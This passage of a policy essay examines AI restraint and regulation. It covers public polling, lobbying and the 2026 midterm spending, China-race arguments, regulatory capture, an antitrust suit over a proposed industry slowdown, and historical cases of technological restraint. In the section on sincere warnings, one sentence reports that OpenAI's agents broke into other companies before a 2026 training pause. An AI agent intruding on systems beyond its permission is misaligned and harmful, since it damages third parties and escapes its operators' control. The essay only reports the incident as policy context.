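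But the exception is a clear guide only if restraint has no catastrophic risks of its own. Someone who believes that falling behind China could mean permanent subjection, or that AI medicine might prevent millions of deaths, sees a possible catastrophe on both sides and still has to compare the probabilities. The exception is more useful for measures that have few downsides, such as stronger security against the theft of a dangerous model.

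Companies have taken some precautions without waiting for proof. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies did not need to know the probability of an attack to decide that the safeguards were worthwhile. But they could still sell the models with these safeguards, so this does not show that they would accept a long delay on the same evidence.

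In their report, Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments that act too early may adopt rules that do not work and are hard to remove, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say which mistake is worse.

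Rules, like technologies, can be irreversible. An agency may defend an outdated rule because its staff depend on it, or companies may support the rule because it keeps out competitors. A government could reduce this danger by giving an early rule an expiry date. It would then have to decide whether to renew the rule in light of new evidence, and a mistaken rule would lapse if nobody could justify it.

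### Why drug regulators face the opposite complaint

Critics often call drug regulators too cautious, while many critics of AI policy want more caution, partly because the two systems put the burden of proof on different people. American companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it since 1938, and that it works since 1962. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. American AI developers generally don't need approval to release a model, so they can do so even when the evidence about it is unclear.

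The two kinds of regulator also get blamed for different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator approves a drug that kills 100 people. Newspapers can name the victims, and politicians will ask who approved the drug. If the regulator instead spends six extra months checking a drug that would have saved 1,000 lives a month, 6,000 people die, but their families may never learn that the drug could have saved them. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to be too cautious.

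Thalidomide strengthened this tendency. Around 1960, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, where an official named Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it. She became a national hero, and Congress soon passed the stricter law of 1962.

The losses from delaying an AI model are often easier to see than the benefits. When a government delays a model, the developer knows how much revenue it has lost, customers miss a product they wanted, and investors may see their shares fall. But nobody can identify the people saved if the delay prevents a disaster. Many of AI's harms, such as a student learning less or a worker being unable to find a job, are also hard to trace to one model. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has more reason to allow a model than to delay it, at least until AI causes harm as visible as thalidomide's.

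There are good reasons to treat AI differently from drugs. A drug usually has a few specific uses, and researchers can test it by comparing patients who take it with similar patients who do not. A general-purpose model is harder to test this way because it has far more uses and there is no similar society without AI to serve as a comparison. If Gans is right that many of AI's harms appear only in wide use, a long trial could delay the benefits and still miss the most important dangers.

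But the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act despite the uncertainty. Doctors can stop prescribing a dangerous drug, though this does not help patients it has already harmed. An AI system that has been copied around the world, or that nobody can control, may be impossible to withdraw. In this respect, the case for testing before release is stronger for the most capable AI models than for most drugs.

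Drug trials also show that approval can be gradual rather than a choice between a ban and a full release. Companies typically test a new drug on dozens of people, then hundreds, then thousands, and they stop if the results are bad. This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, because each stage allows wider use only after the previous one has produced evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly suggest letting low-risk industries use AI freely but keeping it out of the most dangerous uses until the chance of disaster looks small.

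AI companies might even gain from an approval system. Gans cites an argument that a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration could assure customers that an AI product is safe, which would make cautious buyers such as hospitals more willing to adopt it.

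## The view that hesitation serves interests, not the public

Officials who consider limiting AI hear mostly from the companies that would lose money. The American economist Mancur Olson explained this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake usually organise to protect themselves, while large groups whose members each have only a little at stake usually do not, even if they have more to lose in total.

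Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and save 250 million adults $40 each by preventing accidents and fraud. The public would gain $10 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But a company that could lower the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points would save $50 million on average, so it would have good reason to spend $10 million on lobbyists. If a citizen's letter to Congress raised the chance by one in a million, it would be worth far less than a cent to her. She would also get the $40 if other people wrote letters, so she has little reason to write one herself.

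On this view, policy can stay lax even where most voters want limits. In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, Reddy (2026) describes public demand for oversight as a check that takes effect late, because harms take time to surface and lobbying grows with investment. He diagrams these causes but does not measure them. Polls, campaign spending and the American elections of November 2026 provide a partial test.

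### What voters say they want

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) report nearly the same figure, seven months apart. Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Gallup and the progressive pollster Navigator Research (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked about regulation instead.

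| Survey | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026, 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
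| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
| Gallup | 2025, national sample of adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |

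Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats gave the more cautious answer in the last four surveys. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology and so had no obvious reason to favour that result.

The size of the majority depends on the wording, though. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Given a choice between banning a local data centre and allowing it with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the data centre came with safeguards, only 38% did. Most voters also favoured regulation over a halt, preferring mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

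Support for regulation extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries that asked people how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. But the statement is so general that almost anyone can agree with it, including someone who only wants a ban on fake videos.

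People have become warier of AI while using it more. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Pew, although the question changed slightly in between. Among frequent users, 62% want more regulation, according to Navigator Research. A person can consistently use AI and want it regulated. A driver may want a lower speed limit and still drive every day, because staying at home would greatly disrupt her life and hardly make the road safer. Similarly, someone who cancels her chatbot subscription loses a useful tool and has no noticeable effect on the race to develop AI.

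The polls are less informative about what users would give up. Gallup's question refers to slower development but not to specific consequences, such as a more expensive subscription or a medical treatment that arrives two years late.

### How much the issue matters to them

Politicians can ignore what a majority wants on one issue if those voters choose candidates based on other issues. In October 2026, 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on, according to Navigator Research, compared with 61% for inflation and 41% for healthcare. But AI's share had been 7% in December 2025 and 11% in August, and it was rising faster than any other issue's in the survey.

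The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports a much higher figure from a November exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The two results are compatible, because people tend to call an issue important when they consider it by itself. The ranking is a better guide to what decides their votes, and it suggests that until late 2026 few politicians had much to fear from voters on AI.

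Voters also distrust the people who would write the rules. Pew found that 67% have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59% have little or no confidence that companies will develop it responsibly. In Labow's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. People who doubt that anyone will regulate AI competently are hard to mobilize for regulation. Voters' distrust and the low priority they give AI could therefore keep policy lax even if companies did not lobby.

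### Whether mentioning China changes their minds

A majority of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules, even if those rules could hand the lead to China. Swartz reports the result in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

Other surveys show that Americans do care about leading in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. An earlier RAND survey, which used a 0-to-10 scale, had the more hawkish headline *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. When the AP-NORC poll asked about several goals at once, about eight in ten people gave high importance to keeping AI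 under human control and slightly fewer than half to competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, reports that Americans want AI development to slow down but also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. A politician can therefore cite the survey to argue either for slowing development or for outpacing China.

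None of this measures how much support falls when China is mentioned. To measure that, a pollster would have to divide people at random, mention China to only one half, and compare the answers. Change Research told its respondents that the lead could be lost, so its result cannot show how many more would have favoured regulation without that warning.

The America's New Majority Project concluded from a 2024 poll that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI "can soften support" for restrictions, although 66% of respondents preferred to limit rapid development and 19% to allow it. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 study, randomly assigned people different arguments about an arms race, but it covered military investment and cooperation with China, not limits on American developers. The evidence suggests that the China argument weakens support for limits without reversing it,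 but the size of the effect is unknown.

The people most worried about China may want international limits on AI rather than fewer limits. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies that want to influence AI policy can lobby officials or help elect them. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta reported more than $24 million, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. AI investors and executives have since spent far more on elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

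Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors including Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

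Sledge's analysis of official records shows that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the party primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which seems to use a slightly different count. Bores lost even though his supporters outspent his attackers by nearly two to one. The industry's opponents nonetheless often cite his defeat as proof of the influence its money has.

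Over the whole campaign, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress. Two races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that its spending changed more results, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. If a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance, it can expect about 41 winners even if its spending changes no votes.

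Leading the Future's riskier choices did badly. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a committee linked to the group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes her race as the largest bet the AI super PACs made in the general election. But Republicans lost across the country that day, so her defeat does not prove that voters were punishing her for the AI money.

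By then the industry had become more cautious. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, who thinks they had noticed how unpopular AI was. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. These donors also gave elsewhere. Over the whole campaign, Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million and Brockman and his wife $50 million, mostly to help Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. Some of that money had purposes other than opposing AI rules.

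Political spending did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, one of the main beneficiaries in Congress, called for "federal guardrails".

A group that only wants to prevent legislation needs less support than one that wants to pass it. A bill has to get through the House, win 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and avoid a presidential veto. A bill with a 70% chance at each of these stages would have a 34% chance overall. An opponent who halved the chance at just one stage would cut the total to 17%. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election, warning that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

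The election therefore supports Olson only in part. Public First spent more than its rival, which Olson would not expect from a large group with small individual stakes. But its money came from an AI company's founder and other wealthy donors, not from millions of worried citizens. Ordinary voters had more success where they could see the harm. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit. People living beside a data centre may face noise and higher electricity bills, so each has much more at stake than someone with a small share of a national risk.

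### The race with China as a lobbying argument

Olson's theory explains why companies lobby but not how they persuade officials. A company can't expect much sympathy for saying that a rule would lower its profits, so it will do better if it can say that the rule would help China.

In March 2025 OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy by asking for protection from state AI laws and a right to train models on copyrighted material. It argued that without that right, the race with China would effectively be over. Both requests would have saved the company money, partly at the expense of authors who wanted payment for their books. Anthropic cited the same rivalry in its submission that month, but to argue for more rules, asking for tighter export controls on chips and government testing of powerful models.

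The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has argued since 2023 that talk of an arms race helps those companies resist regulation and win public support for their expansion. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, finds little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence and fears that American claims about a race could start one.

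The argument about competition with China has affected policy. In 2026 Trump cancelled an order on AI testing hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Two weeks later he signed a version that asked companies to voluntarily submit new models 30 days before release instead of 90. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says opponents of regulation constantly cite competition with China and used this argument to block the first draft.

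Trump may sincerely believe, without companies having persuaded him, that a lead over China is worth the risk, and an argument that is convenient for an industry can still be correct. Policies that few voters want are better evidence of the industry's influence. In December 2025 Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes the order as support for industry lobbyists. Only 16% of likely voters would bar states from regulating AI, according to the AI Policy Institute.

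Chinese companies can use the argument too. Abiri cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks lenient rules may give Chinese AI firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. If officials in each country relax their rules because the other has, companies in both will benefit regardless of which country wins.

### The charge that a slowdown is itself capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or part of it, shapes the rules that govern it for its own advantage. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of this after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. According to Garekar, Sacks thought the proposal would protect the leading companies and hold back newer rivals. He also pointed out that a developer could face huge legal claims if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack. If the unreleased models at Amodei's company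 were frightening, he wrote, the company could slow down without anyone's permission.

Several smaller developers agree with him about competition. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, said that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of a few labs. The search company Perplexity advised people to be sceptical whenever a company seeks regulation that protects its market position. All three comments come from WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, a report by NPR. NPR discloses that it receives financial support from Anthropic.

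Economists have good reason to take the charge seriously, because an established company might welcome an expensive rule that its challengers cannot afford. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would take half the revenue of a company that brings in $100 million a year, but it would be trivial for Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in half a year.

But a slowdown does not always favour the leader. Suppose the leading developer's model scores 100 on capability, a follower's scores 90, and each developer gains 10 points every six months. The table shows their scores after a year under different limits.

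| Limit | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 110 |
| Everyone stops | 100 | 90 |
| Nobody may go above 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the leader slows to half speed | 110 | 110 |

A general freeze would preserve the leader's advantage, as Bellamy fears, but a limit only on models more powerful than today's best would let the follower catch up and take away the leader's main selling point. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore strong against a general freeze or a costly licence for every developer, and weak against a limit on frontier models alone.

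Trump instead asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and concluded that the danger was a hoax. But if strong regulation would ruin these companies, profit can hardly be their reason for asking for it. Sacks's point about lawsuits has a similar difficulty, because a company that fears enormous damage claims must think its product might cause the damage.

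The critics also have interests. Those behind in AI development profit from being free to catch up, and Sacks is a technology investor. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a weak second-hand source, cites a Transformer report that Perplexity gave $100,000 to Leading the Future.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent other subscribers nationwide.

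The plaintiffs trace the alleged agreement mainly to 12 September, when Amodei published his proposal and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They also cite the July letter about competitive pressure as evidence that the companies had begun to coordinate earlier (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

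Voluntary restraint can be hard to distinguish from collusion. Two developers who escape a prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to hold back are in the same position as two shops that agree to keep their prices high, and competition law prohibits such price agreements because they benefit the shops at their customers' expense. An agreement between AI companies might save lives, raise profits or do both, and a judge cannot tell which from the companies' payoffs alone.

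American courts have been hostile to the idea that safety excuses agreements to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society had argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs, who likewise argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

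The plaintiffs still have to prove there was an agreement. Executives who praise a rival's essay on the same day have not necessarily promised each other anything, and companies are generally free to ask the government for rules together. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before it began work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. His remark may be harder to defend in court than Amodei's request.

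The case was at an early stage in late September. The plaintiffs had only proposed to represent other subscribers, and none of the four companies had commented by the day after the filing. Even an unsuccessful suit could make companies more nervous about discussing a slowdown.

### Telling sincere warnings from self-serving ones

An executive can believe in a danger and also profit from a rule against it, so it is rarely possible to sort people into the honest and the cynical. But some behaviour is much easier to explain if the warnings are sincere.

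One sign that a company is acting for the public is that it gives something up before its rivals do. OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026 is a weak example because its agents had just broken into other companies, so it had lawsuits and its reputation to think about as well as public safety. A long pause without such an incident would be more convincing.

The timing of a warning can also be evidence of its motive. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI was not founded until that December, so he had no leading position to defend. This makes it less likely that he invented the danger for commercial reasons, but it does not show that any particular rule he supports today serves the public.

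The details of a company's proposals are better evidence of its motives. A company that mainly wants safety should accept legal liability for harm, exempt small developers whose models pose little danger, and support limits that let its rivals catch up. One that mainly wants to keep its lead will prefer expensive licences for everyone and protection from lawsuits. Another test is to compare what executives tell the public with what they tell each other. If the antitrust suit goes far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal messages, a court might learn whether the companies discussed a slowdown to prevent disasters or to save money.

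Opponents of regulation deserve the same scrutiny. Someone who objects to a safety rule because it would help China should not have that objection to rules China already has, such as security assessments for generative AI. If companies and donors who make this argument oppose those rules just as strongly, they are probably more worried about the cost than about China.

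## The view that restraint is possible, and the historical record

Companies and governments have sometimes held back from other dangerous technologies that they had strong reasons to pursue. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that this has happened more often than people suppose. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, writes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people commonly slow technologies down on purpose, even when the caution is probably excessive.

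Both reject the assumption that people will always build a technology if it promises enough money or power, though neither claims that restraining AI would be easy.

### How Maas and Grace choose their cases

Maas defines restraint as "a decision to withhold indefinitely" from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. This leaves out temporary pauses, which Grace includes along with general slowdowns and moving researchers from dangerous work to safer work.

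AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. Someone must have expected to gain a lot from a technology and given it up because of harm to other people. A country that gives up nuclear weapons because it fears being bombed would not qualify. Restraining AI to prevent extinction would not fully qualify either, since the developers would die too. The risk to their own lives should make restraint easier than in the cases AI Impacts looks for, at least among developers who believe in the danger.

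Maas lists dozens of possible cases of restraint from the history of technology. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The Soviet Union abandoned an early version of the internet. English inventors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

Some of Maas's examples are not restraint by his own definition. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which was introduced in 1733, but nobody had decided against using it. Maas admits that it is often hard to establish why people gave up a technology.

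Grace's list includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning, and she describes it as a set of guesses. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three cases that AI Impacts has investigated in more depth: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Geoengineering might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet scientists and campaigners have prevented most experiments. Harvard researchers, for example, planned a test flight over Sweden that would not have released any particles. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, reports that the project's advisers put it on hold about a month after Indigenous and environmental groups objected.

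The five cases below are better known. For each, it helps to ask how much people wanted the technology, whether something else could replace it, whether others could detect a breach, and whether a visible harm came first.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules. The rules required stronger containment for riskier work and still ruled out a few experiments.

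Scientists badly wanted to do this research, but there was hardly any commercial demand for it. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, was founded only in 1976. Researchers could do other experiments during the pause, and they later used bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but a scientist who broke the pause would have struggled to publish the results. The scientists paused because of a possible danger, before any accident had happened.

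The rules came under more strain once researchers had something to gain by finishing first. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the authorities had not yet certified. They destroyed the material, but the breach became public only months later. American officials relaxed most of the rules within a few years, as the dangers came to look smaller than scientists had feared.

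### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, when other propellants were already cheap. Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of these bans by 5 to 25 percentage points, although he spent only a few hours on each of his cases.

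CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration because the available substitutes were worse. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs, and they soon strengthened the agreement into a ban. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has stopped making nearly all of the chemicals the protocol covers.

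Demand for CFCs was strong, and the industry had resisted limits for years. But DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A ban threatened DuPont less because it could expect to sell the replacements. Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol easier to accept, and the treaty gave companies a reason to develop better ones.

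Breaches were also fairly easy to detect. Few companies made CFCs, governments had to report how much their countries produced, and scientists could measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

### Supersonic passenger flight

In the 1960s American, Soviet and European engineers were developing supersonic airliners. Congress stopped paying for the American one in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land in the United States. The European airliner, Concorde, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines bought it.

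This is the weakest of the five cases because demand was low. Concorde burned a lot of fuel and its tickets were expensive, while an ordinary jet could make the same journey in a few more hours. Airlines might well have lost interest without a ban, although the ban also reduced demand by closing most overland routes.

The American ban on civilian supersonic flight over land had lasted more than 50 years when Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025. Anyone on the ground could detect a breach by hearing the sonic boom, and the harm was clear well before the ban. In a 1964 experiment, the government produced more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City, and about a quarter of the residents said they could not learn to live with them.

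### Human reproductive cloning

Scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning to produce babies. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. The United States has no federal ban. A few people have claimed to have cloned a baby, but none has produced convincing evidence.

Few people want to have a clone, and most people who cannot conceive can use fertility treatment, use a donor, or adopt. A breach would be hard to detect, since a private clinic could attempt cloning in secret. Cloning had not harmed any humans, but the results in animals were discouraging. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

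Grace finds human cloning and genetic modification notable because many countries hold back from them without an explicit agreement, even though she thinks these technologies would make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, even though such work might have put the country ahead. But any national advantage from edited babies would take decades to appear, so this case is weak evidence about whether countries would restrain technologies that could give them power within a few years.

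### Nuclear weapons

Governments wanted nuclear weapons at least as much as companies wanted CFCs, and the first attempt to restrain the weapons failed. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites as one lesson of this failure that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

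Later agreements on nuclear testing were more successful. In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people around the world began to worry about radiation in food and milk. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect an explosion from far away. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. Both countries then moved their tests underground and kept developing new weapons.

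Restraint has also limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but today only nine do. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that governments undertook or considered, and they abandoned most of them.

Many of these countries had a substitute for their own nuclear weapons, because a nuclear-armed ally had promised to protect them. Sweden had no such promise but gave up its programme in 1968. According to Harrison, its leaders thought a small arsenal would be expensive, would not deter many attacks and might draw the country into a war, and by then the public had turned against the idea.

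The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets inspectors check whether members are diverting nuclear material to weapons. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke calls this level of control by an international body unprecedented for a voluntary agreement. He thinks governments accepted it because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, and Hiroshima had made that danger easy to imagine. The inspections have not always worked. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

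### The pattern in the five cases

The table splits nuclear weapons into testing and proliferation because the answers differ.

| Case | Demand | Substitute | Could others detect a breach? | Visible harm first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Strong among scientists, weak among companies | Other experiments, weakened bacteria | Partly, through publication | No | Seven-month pause, then safety rules |
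| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Strong | Partial at first, good later | Mostly | Yes, before the 1987 treaty | Almost complete phase-out |
| Supersonic passenger flight | Weak | Ordinary jets | Easily | Yes, sonic booms | American ban over land for more than 50 years |
| Human reproductive cloning | Weak | Fertility treatment, donors, adoption | Hardly | Only in animals | No confirmed birth |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Strong | Underground tests | Easily | Yes, fallout | Three powers stopped in 1963 |
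| Spread of nuclear weapons | Strong in some countries | An ally's protection | Partly | Yes, Hiroshima | Nine countries have them |

Restraint has sometimes held even when companies or governments badly wanted a technology. In most of those cases a substitute was available, and in others there was some way to detect a breach. Where nobody could properly check compliance, as with cloning, few people wanted to cheat. Visible harm seems to have encouraged restraint, but scientists paused their work on recombinant DNA without it.

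Substitutes and detection work best together. Suppose a technology is worth 100 to a country and a substitute is worth 90, so the country gains only 10 by cheating. If it would lose 50 when caught, a chance of detection above 20% would deter it. Without the substitute, it would gain 100 by cheating, and even certain detection would not deter it.

All five cases involve at least some success, so failures are worth examining too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but had no system of inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) attributes later breaches to this gap. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining. Its nuclear arsenal already gave it a powerful deterrent, but this substitute for biological weapons was not enough to secure compliance without a means of detecting breaches.

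The United States long treated strong encryption software as a weapon, which, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), held back its wider development and use until 1996. By then online shops needed encryption to protect card numbers, it had no substitute, and anyone could copy the code across a border. All three made the limits hard to maintain, and the government relaxed most of them over the next few years.

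These two failures are consistent with the idea that restraint fails when demand is strong and there is either no good substitute or no way to detect cheating. They do not prove it, because seven examples are too few to separate the possible causes, and someone else might reasonably fill in parts of the table differently.

### The sceptics' replies

Sceptics object that the hopeful cases are a biased sample, because AI Impacts searches for promising examples of restraint. To know how often restraint works, one would also have to count the failed attempts. Twenty successes would be impressive out of 25 attempts, but not out of 500. Maas replies that there is also a bias against cases of restraint, because people remember the weapons that armies used and forget the ones that nobody built. Both points are right, so nobody knows the success rate.

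A list of treaties is less open to this objection because it includes agreements that worked badly. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments signed 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

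Wan and colleagues conclude that states accept verification when they trust each other somewhat and are very vulnerable to each other. That is plausible, but the researchers counted agreements and did not test what caused them. Their figures also do not show how often states kept the agreements that lacked oversight.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, thinks AI belongs in a different group. His book *The Coming Wave* compares it with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which are used throughout the economy. According to a review from Air University, he counts 24 earlier technologies of this kind and says all of them spread around the world. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out most foreign technology for centuries, but Suleyman concludes that in the long run "none of it worked". Mitcham and Fuchs point out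 that he also insists containment must be possible, which is not entirely consistent with that conclusion.

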